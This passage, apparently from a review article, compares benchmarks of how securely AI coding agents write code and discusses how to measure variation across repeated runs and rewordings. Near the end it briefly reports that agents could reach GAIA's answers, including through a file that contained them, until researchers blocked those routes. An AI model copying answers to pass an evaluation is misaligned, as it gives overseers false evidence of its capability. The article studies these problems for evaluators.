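| Deserialization | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
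| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

In an injection attack, a program runs an attacker's data as instructions. Deserialization turns stored data back into program objects, so an attacker who controls that data may be able to create dangerous ones. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf.

Agents did best when the defence was a normal part of writing the code well. In one task, they had to run a system command that attaches a storage device to a folder. Four agents passed the command and its arguments as a list, which prevents an attacker from adding a second command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a single string for the shell, which does not prevent this. Both versions passed the functional tests.

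Careful testing can still miss an attack. In another task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a component that imports settings from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem they revealed with corrupt archives. None of the checks used a malicious archive, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

Agents did worst when security depended on a policy that the specification didn't state. In one information-exposure task, they had to write the settings for signing a software report, including a password. All six agents formatted the password like the neighbouring settings, so the program printed it in the reports that users publish. In a request-forgery task, the specification required reading a file from a given address. The official fix restricts reading to one folder, but all six agents allowed reading any file on the server.

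One objection to such tasks is that they fail agents for breaking rules nobody gave them. OpenAI counted a similar problem as a defect in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A function name is arbitrary, though, while hardly anyone would want a server to give its private files to strangers. Still, the right policy is sometimes a matter of judgement, and the experts who reviewed the specifications weren't asked whether a programmer could have inferred the right policy. The objection has little effect on the overall result, since excluding the 15 vulnerabilities in the two lowest families would raise Claude Fable 5's joint pass rate only from 25.1% to 27.4%.

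## Whether better coding scores bring more secure code

Wu and colleagues tested agents on LSCBench and found that they completed most of their tasks, but at most about a quarter of their attempts both worked and were secure. If security improves with programming ability, this problem will shrink on its own and won't need a separate score. Studies of successive versions show whether newer models write safer code, and comparisons of current models show whether those that program better also write safer code.

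### Successive versions of the same models

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) compared four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama. Each of the 12 models wrote ten solutions to each of the 119 short tasks in CWEval, for a total of 14,280 programs. A task counted as solved if at least one of the ten programs passed. By that measure, the newest version in every family wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks. The newest GPT model wrote a program that was both working and secure for 81.5% of them, the newest Claude for 75% and the newest Llama for about 64%. The gaps between the two rates were 10, 17.7 and 25.2 percentage points, respectively.

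Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points. That figure fits a single version upgrade, such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. In their statistical model, the gap narrows by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude over all four versions. Llama's gap narrows by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. "Not safer" fairly describes Llama but not GPT. It may also understate the security of GPT-5.2, the newest GPT model, because they switched off its reasoning to make it comparable with older versions.

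In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a larger study on the same tasks. They followed seven families through three releases each and collected 100 solutions per task from 32 models, or 380,800 programs. Five of the families are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model. With one attempt per task, the gap changed as follows between each family's first and newest flagship:

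| Family | Weights | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | closed | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | open | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | open | −5.6 |
| Qwen | open | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | open | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | open | −3.7 |
| Google | closed | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |

No model family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure. Google's models did get safer, although their gap only fell from about 31 points to 28. The functional pass rate rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from about 45% to 30%. The gap shrank so little because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more working programs, and some of the additional ones were insecure.

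Part of the improvement in both studies may come from memorization. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data.

Newer versions are not always safer. OpenAI's gap was slightly narrower for GPT-5 than for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. Cheaper models also tended to be less secure than the flagships released alongside them. The flagship was more secure in eight of the nine comparisons with a statistically significant difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote nearly as much working code as DeepSeek V4 Pro but fewer secure programs, a difference that a functional score would not show.

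### The disagreement about open-weight models

Cannavale and colleagues concluded that closed models improve while open-weight models stagnate. But in the later study, every open-weight family narrowed its gap significantly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, had about as wide a gap as Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model.

Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of families, since Llama was the only open-weight family in the first study. Two details of that study are consistent with this explanation. By the study's own dates, the Llama versions run from April 2024 to January 2025, while the GPT versions run until December 2025. The last Llama version, Llama 4 Scout, also uses 17 billion parameters at a time, while the three before it use 70 billion. Cannavale and colleagues did not have the computing power for the largest Llama 4 model.

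Results for single weaknesses don't divide between open and closed models either, so a buyer can't infer much about security from whether a model's weights are public. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays an attacker's text in a way that makes visitors' browsers run it as code. OpenAI's newest flagship avoided this flaw in every working program, and DeepSeek and MiniMax reduced it sharply. Almost all of Qwen's working programs still contained it, and Moonshot's results got worse.

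### Weaknesses that persist or return

Both studies found that nearly all models fail on log injection. A program that copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks lets an attacker add a false entry on a new line. Removing the line breaks takes one step, so difficulty can't explain the failures. HTTP response splitting, in which line breaks let an attacker add headers to a server's reply, is almost as persistent. GPT-5 is the exception, with more than half of its working programs secure, but OpenAI's next flagship model lost part of that gain.

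Other weaknesses came back after earlier models had mostly avoided them. One is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data. Cannavale and colleagues found it in fewer than 10% of the working programs that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the relevant tasks, but in all of those from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think the newer models attempt more complicated memory handling.

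Santos de Moura and colleagues traced another regression to a specific change in the code. When asked for a function that searches a text for a pattern, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. This makes the function more capable but also vulnerable, because some regular expressions take extremely long to run on certain texts, and an attacker who supplies both can stall the program.

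CWEval has so few tasks per weakness type that any one of these regressions may be specific to its task. Still, they show that an average can improve while particular weaknesses get worse, which matters, for example, to someone whose software depends on memory safety.

### Adding features to real projects

CWEval's functions are about ten lines long. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *SusVibes*, a benchmark that asks coding agents to add features to open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting an agent's code with little review.) The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has 186 tasks covering 79 weakness types. The average project has 236,000 lines, and the reference solution changes 175 of them.

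Each task starts from a change that fixed a real vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues take the version just before the fix and have an agent delete the whole vulnerable feature. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature, and a third checks that the request covers everything in the repaired version. The project's existing tests become the functional tests, and the tests its maintainers added with the fix become the security tests. As in LSCBench, a task is valid only if the tests pass and fail as they should on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the project without the feature.

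The best agent in the paper, the open-source SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, completed 57% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs a public leaderboard on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the leaderboard counts only 179 of them because the security tests for the other 21 depend on details an agent could hardly guess. In one task for Jinja, a library for building web pages, the test requires an error containing "Spaces are not allowed". An agent blocked the attack with a broader check but failed because its error message was different. For the ICML version of SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those tied to one solution. Endor also discards solutions that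 agents looked up or remembered.

The first two rows below come from Compagna's April 2026 report. The others come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), an Endor article from September. The last column is derived from the other two columns.

| Agent software and model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
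| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The best joint pass rate more than doubled in about six months, so security is improving on large tasks too. But the three strongest agents are about equally likely to leave a flaw in working code, and Fable 5.1 has a higher joint pass rate than Opus 5 because it completes more tasks.

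In one of Fable 5.1's successes, the safe and unsafe code differed only in the order of two lines. An old version of Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, could record an array's new length before copying its contents, which made a later safety check pass when it should have failed. The fix copies the contents first. Haynes notes that code with the two lines in the unsafe order would still pass every functional test.

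Endor's figures can also be used to test whether coding scores predict security. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from Endor Labs, listed 21 combinations of model and agent software in June, and Haynes's article adds five. Across all 26, the correlation between functional and joint pass rates is 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is inevitable, because an agent that completes few tasks can't complete many securely. Among the 19 combinations that complete at least 60% of the tasks, the correlation is only 0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few cases. In June, Cursor completed 84.9% of the tasks with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but its joint pass rate was 24.0% with GPT-5.5 and 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6.

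The agent software also matters. Claude Fable 5 had a joint pass rate of 19.6% in Claude Code, while Endor Labs measured 29% for the same model in Cursor. A coding score can therefore help a buyer rule out weak models, but it is little help in choosing the safest of the strong ones.

### Kabanov's study

In July 2026, the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov reported results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on all 200 SusVibes tasks. Checkmarx, which sells security testing, commissioned and funded the study but says it had no part in the design or conclusions. According to the trade publication Express Computer, the models completed 83–95% of the tasks, and 24–36% of their solutions were both working and secure. *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx's web page on the study, instead gives 24–36% as the share of working code that was secure. The two readings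 differ by only a few points because most of the code worked.

Express Computer describes the secure share as flat, although functional pass rates had risen from 44–61% a generation earlier. That older range matches the results for Claude Sonnet 4 in the first version of the SusVibes paper, which Compagna reprints. In those results, only 6–12.5% of solutions both worked and were secure. If Kabanov was comparing against those results, that share has at least roughly doubled.

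On Endor's leaderboard, the same four models have joint pass rates of 14.5–24.0%, well below Kabanov's figures. Endor excludes copied and remembered solutions, which probably explains part of the difference, and the choice of agent software may explain more of it. In both sources, most of the working code was vulnerable.

### Veracode's series

Veracode, which sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, reports much higher scores. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* describes the test, in which a model receives a comment saying what a function should do, with no mention of security, and completes the function. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weakness types. Veracode's own static analysis grades the results.

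Veracode's July press release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average security pass rate at 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% across 18 models, which it calls the first meaningful gain since the series began in July 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%.

The gain is real for some weaknesses but smaller than it looks. The July leaderboard had 11 models and the October one 18, so the average reflects which models Veracode included as well as how they improved. Veracode gives the previous record as 68%, but *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a February TechRadar article by a Veracode executive, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models scored 70% or more. So the best score may have risen by three points or less since then.

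Pass rates depend far more on the type of weakness than on the model. Models passed 87% of the tasks on weak encryption and 84% of those on SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. They passed 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and 13% of those on log injection. These four figures average about 51%, not 62%, so they probably include older models. Veracode attributes most of the recent gain to better results on cross-site scripting. Its low result for log injection matches what the two university studies found by running attacks, so the scanner alone probably does not explain it.

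Endor, Checkmarx and Veracode all benefit commercially if generated code looks unsafe. But the university studies reach the same broad conclusion, and Endor and Veracode have both reported improvements that weaken the case for buying their products.

### Why one model can score 70% or 20%

GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, so its scores show how much the result depends on the test:

| | Veracode | SusVibes, as run by Endor |
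|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 20.1% |
| Weakness types | 4 | 72 |
| Typical task | Complete one function | Change about 190 lines in an existing project |
| Grader | Static analysis | Tests that run the code |
| Must the code do its job? | No | Yes |

The requirement that solutions work accounts for only a modest part of the 50-point difference. Of Sol's working solutions on SusVibes, 29.7% were secure, so dropping it would raise Sol's score by perhaps ten points.

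The choice of weakness types could account for much more. Half of Veracode's tasks concern encryption and SQL injection, which models usually handle well. The average score would be about 85% on those two types alone and about 15% on only cross-site scripting and log injection. Grading by static analysis may also raise Veracode's scores, since it can miss flaws that a security test would catch.

Another comparison suggests that these three factors are not the whole explanation. CWEval runs attacks, requires working code and covers 31 weakness types, yet 66% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs were working and secure, compared with 15.1% on Endor's leaderboard. CWEval's tasks are far shorter, which probably matters because an agent in a large project has to find out which part of the program is responsible for each check.

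SusVibes also selects its tasks differently. Each is a feature that a human programmer once got wrong, so the benchmark concentrates on places where mistakes are easy to make. The same is true of LSCBench, where even the smallest tasks had low joint pass rates. This suggests that how tasks are selected may matter more than their size, although LSCBench's smallest tasks are also set in real projects and are longer than CWEval's.

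Results on new applications fit this explanation. The security company Theori, which sells penetration testing (simulated attacks on a customer's software), had five models build 28 applications, which it then attacked. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that SQL injection and cross-site scripting barely appeared. Yet Compagna found an average joint pass rate of only 5.9% on the 70 SusVibes tasks in the wider injection category. Models seem to avoid the textbook form of a flaw but still reproduce it in code where people missed it too. However, the two studies did not test the same models, and Compagna's were mostly older.

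The flaw Theori found most often, at 21%, was code that lets an attacker exhaust a server's resources, for example by requesting an unlimited number of records. Veracode's four weakness types don't cover this. Access-control flaws made up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a rewritten content management system with hundreds of entry points. A test made of short functions would be of little use in predicting that increase.

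Each of these scores therefore compares models only on its own kind of task, and even the models' ranking may differ on another test.

### Asking for secure code

These tests arguably measure careless use, since a sensible user would ask for secure code and a sensible company would review the code before release. If either step solved the problem, the model's default behaviour would matter much less.

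A general reminder to write secure code usually helps only a little. In Kabanov's study, telling the models to follow security best practices raised the share of working and secure solutions by 1–8 points. Endor's agents get a similar instruction in every task, so its low scores already include any benefit from it. On LSCBench, the effect of a sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities ranged from one point to more than 21, depending on the model. The different wording may explain some of the gap between the two studies' results, but nobody has compared the two instructions on the same tasks.

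More specific warnings can make agents' code less likely to work. In one test, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to identify the likely weakness types, and in another they told the agents which type the task involved. Both methods made some solutions safer but reduced the functional pass rate by about 7 points. Compagna, summarising the first version of the paper, says that the losses cancelled the gains, so the joint pass rate did not rise.

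When Kabanov had the model list possible threats before writing any code, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose sharply, to 43–49%. Having the model reason for longer did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

Detailed rules may help too. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells security training and rules for coding agents, tested more than 30 models in November 2026. It found that vague instructions did little, but detailed rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. The average reduction was 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the riskier half. The company was testing its own product, though it reports the same averages for rules written by others.

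Its results also show that rankings can change between tests. Without any rules, GPT-6 Luna had a risk score of 19.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 43.6, where lower is better. But on Veracode's test, Opus 5.5 tied for first and Luna tied for seventh.

Developers can also choose libraries that make insecure code harder to write. Some CWEval tasks ask a program to check a signed token, which proves who a user is. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs did this insecurely but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token. In a task on loading data files, the prompt imported an unsafe loader for Python. Most models used it, and 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw.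 Giving an agent safe functions to call may therefore improve security more than telling it to be careful.

### Reviewing the code afterwards

Kabanov added a separate security review by the model after the threat list, which brought the share of working and secure solutions to 47–56%, up from 24–36%. About half of the solutions were still broken or insecure, and the whole procedure used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

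Human review could catch more vulnerabilities, but it would cost more. Claude Fable 5.1's run on SusVibes cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. To find out which ones, a reviewer would have to read all 156, which Haynes calculated would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. Many companies already review code for other reasons, so the added cost of checking for vulnerabilities would be lower. The estimate assumes that half an hour is enough to find a flaw that the project's original programmers missed.

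Automated tools can narrow the search, but they raise false alarms. About half of the security problems flagged in Kabanov's study were not real. Theori's scans produced 8,827 detections, and 434 remained after the company merged duplicates and tried to exploit the rest.

A team that lists threats and reviews its code will ship fewer vulnerabilities than the default scores suggest. But the benefit varies by model and method, and an evaluator has to run the same security tests to measure it. The most useful score for such a team comes from tests run with its own prompts and review steps.

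### Whether models know that their code is insecure

A model can review its own code effectively only if it recognises its mistakes. Kabanov found that most models could describe the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model named the necessary defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. Those failures weren't due to missing knowledge, which helps explain why having a model review its finished code improves it somewhat.

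*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence is a useful guide to which programs need checking. The study used 36,000 programs that three models wrote for 100 Python tasks. After each program, the researchers asked the model how likely it was that the program was secure. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure will be secure.

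To measure calibration, they sorted the *N* programs into ten bands by stated confidence. If band *i* contains *n*ᵢ programs, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{secure share}_i - \text{average confidence}_i\bigr|$$

The best possible error is 0. A model that always states 90% confidence and writes secure code 15% of the time has an error of 0.75. The errors were 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, and nearly all of the error came from overconfidence. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 38.3% of all programs were insecure despite being rated by the model as at least 80% likely to be secure. The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini assigned to their own tokens predicted security less well, with errors of about 0.8.

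The models were overconfident far more often on 125 tasks that required them to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. Between 70% and 83% of those repairs were insecure even though the model had stated at least 80% confidence.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. On the Python tasks, Siddiq and colleagues asked the model to assume that its program worked, but they counted every program that didn't work as insecure. A model that judged the security of its code correctly could therefore appear overconfident because of an ordinary bug. The three models are also much weaker than current flagships, which may judge their own code better.

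Siddiq and colleagues also tried using the models' confidence to decide which programs to repair. They corrected the models' stated probabilities with a statistical model fitted to other tasks, then sent a program back for repair, up to three times, if its corrected probability of being secure was below 50%. The repairs removed few of the vulnerabilities and often broke programs that had worked. The models rarely succeeded when a repair required replacing an unsafe function.

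## Measuring variation across repeat runs and rewordings

Most of the security results above come from one wording of each task, and Wu and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt per task in LSCBench. Another attempt, or another way of asking, might have ended differently. People use "variability" for at least three things, which an evaluator needs to keep apart:

- A repeat run of the identical prompt gives a different result.
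- A rewording gives a different result.
- The text of the answer changes, but the result doesn't.

The result is whatever the grader records, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, has an example of text that changes while the facts stay the same. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A reader would accept either, since Queens is part of New York City, but a word-for-word comparison would count them as different.

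A stability test for code should include security tests, because a model's functional score can be perfectly stable while its joint functional and security score is not. Suppose a model writes the archive-unpacking function with the safe filter on one run and without it on the next. Both versions pass the functional tests, but only the first passes the security tests.

### Why temperature zero does not make answers repeatable

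The Feynman answers were generated at temperature 0, which involves no random sampling. They differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to work out the probability of each token. Adding them in a different order changes the last digits of the result, which usually has no effect on the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one has the higher probability, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

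The order of additions varies because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. The server would give the same answer if it received the same batch again, but a user can't control other people's requests. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, because a seed controls only the random draws.

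Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the server slower, and in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. More precise arithmetic is another remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found almost no variation in accuracy with 32-bit numbers. Evaluators who run the model themselves can use these remedies, but customers of a commercial service generally have to accept its settings.

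Answers can also vary when a server handles one request at a time, without batching. Such servers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that repeat runs matched exactly in all ten configurations when this reuse was switched off. Switching it on changed the course that the small model Qwen2.5-7B took in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. Agents are especially exposed because one changed token can lead to a different tool call, and so to different information at every later step.

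Even at temperature 0, repeat runs can differ in their results as well as their wording. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences in final answers and generated code. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points across runs. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. Evaluators therefore need repeat runs at any temperature, preferably with the settings that users will have.

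### pass^k and outcome consistency

The measure pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, comes from the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 0.33, but this method overestimates on average when there are few attempts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, favour such "all-of-k" reporting because average accuracy doesn't measure how likely a system is to work properly every time someone uses it.

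Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which treats steady failure as consistent too. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the model solves task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The score equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the average chance that two independent runs of the same task agree. A consistency score of 0.36 therefore means two runs agree 68% of the time.

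The two models from the first section that both score 80% look very different on these measures:

| Measure | Model A: 80% chance on every task | Model B: always solves the same 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Chance that two runs agree | 68% | 100% |

Model B's failures are also easier to manage, because a developer can learn which tasks to give to a person instead.

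Using few repeat runs inflates outcome consistency, because a model can succeed several times in a row by luck. With *K* runs per task, the expected excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. Model A would score 0.68 on average with two runs and 0.49 with five, and approach 0.36 only with many more. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of runs.

Figures from the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues can't be compared with the final figures either. According to the research group's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so succeeding in four runs out of five scored the same as succeeding in half of them.

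### Prompt robustness and its blind spot

For rewordings, Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy on reworded tasks by the accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on rewordings}}{\text{accuracy on original prompts}},\ 1\right)$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, prompt robustness is 0.90. The ratio measures how much of its performance a model keeps, on average, when users phrase things their own way.

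But the ratio can miss many changes in individual results. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. When the tasks are reworded, it fails 15 of those 80 but solves 15 of the 20 it had failed before. Accuracy is still 80% and the ratio is 1, although the result changed on 30 tasks. If the model gains more tasks than it loses, the cap still keeps the ratio at 1.

*Same Request, Different Answer* also tested school mathematics problems. Reusing calculations saved in the server's cache turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. The experiment varied the cache rather than the wording, but an accuracy ratio would miss offsetting changes from either source.

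An evaluator can avoid this by reporting separately how many tasks the model started failing and how many it started passing after each rewording. Even then, the counts include changes that would have happened without any rewording. Model A gives different results on 32% of tasks when it runs the same prompt twice, so 30 changed tasks out of 100 would not be evidence that the rewording had an effect.

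### Separating wording from chance

Finding out whether wording matters takes several wordings of each task and several runs of each wording, which statisticians call a crossed design. Here are two tasks with two wordings each and four runs per wording:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task X | 4/4 | 0/4 | 50% |
| Task Y | 2/4 | 2/4 | 50% |

The model solves each task half the time. The result appears to depend on the wording for task X and only on chance for task Y. Running each wording once would not reliably distinguish the tasks, because the two runs on task Y would also disagree half the time. Repeating only the first wording would make task X look perfectly stable.

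*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) confirmed the advantage of varying the wording over repeating runs in a simulation of a language model that grades answers. The simulated grader always gave the same score to the same answer under the same instructions, so repeat runs could not show any variation. Grading 210 answers under each of three wordings of the instructions produced estimates of the wording's effect that were correct on average.

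Four runs of each wording are too few to judge a single task, so the evidence has to come from the whole set of tasks. If wording made no difference and every run had a 50% chance of success, the two wordings would score 4/4 and 0/4 in about one task in 128, and 3/4 and 1/4 in one in eight.

Messing uses a statistical model to divide the variation into parts. For one language model at one temperature, with *N* tasks, *V* wordings and *R* runs of each, a simplified version of the formula for the uncertainty in the average score is

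$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}\times\text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

The wording term covers phrasings that make the tasks harder or easier overall. The task × wording term covers phrasings that help on some tasks and hurt on others. If a rewording makes a model fail 15 tasks it had passed and pass 15 it had failed, it adds only to the task × wording term, which is why the accuracy ratio misses it.

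Adding tasks doesn't shrink the wording term, so a benchmark with one wording keeps this error even if it has thousands of tasks. Adding repeat runs shrinks only the last term. Messing found that repeats were a poor use of a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Running every question three times with one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that was based on a small pilot and added questions first, then wordings.

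That result is about estimating an average precisely. Testing whether a user will get the same output twice still requires running the same prompt twice. Messing also found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the MMLU average, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. But individual answers may have changed more than the average did, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

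How much variation comes from wording and how much from chance also depends on what is scored. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeat runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeat runs for 34%. Some prompts added an example or told the model to adopt a creative persona, so the prompt figures reflect more than rewording.

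A fully crossed design with five wordings and five runs of each takes 25 runs per task, so Messing's advice to start with a small pilot makes sense for stability tests too. The pilot can show whether wording or chance causes most of the changes, and the evaluator can then use the remaining runs to study the larger source.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two agent benchmarks, neither of which is mainly about coding. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and its grader compares the agent's short answer with the known one. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and the grader checks the final state of the database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because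 the other 24 contained errors.

The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and tested five rewordings written by GPT-4o. They also simulated tool failures, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Consistency covers an agent's steps and resource use as well as its results.

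Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the research group's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists outcome consistencies from 0.58 to 0.84 and prompt robustness from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60 and, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, an accuracy of 62.8%. It must have had mixed results across runs on at least 40% of the questions, since each such question can lower the total consistency score by at most 1.

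Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures, but their sensitivity to rewording varied greatly and was higher on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leaves few valid sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows with each step.

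How small the gains look depends partly on the measure. The weakest agent on GAIA solved only 12.9% of the questions but tied for the highest outcome consistency because it failed so steadily. A model that goes from failing almost every question to solving half of them may become less consistent but much more useful.

Outcome consistency can change little even when a model improves greatly for customers who need every attempt to succeed, as OpenAI's results on τ-bench show. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.829. These figures fit three runs per task, not five. They imply that the number of tasks with mixed results barely changed, from six of 26 to five, but the number solved on every run rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. That raises pass^3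 from about half to about 70%.

GPT-5.5 also scored 1.00 for prompt robustness on τ-bench, up from 0.87 for GPT-5.2. Because the score is capped and changes can cancel out, the 1.00 means only that rewording didn't lower GPT-5.5's average accuracy.

The study has other limits. It used one set of agent software per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues note that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also had to block three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them. An agent that copies its answers would appear both accurate and consistent.

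### Does capability make stability redundant?

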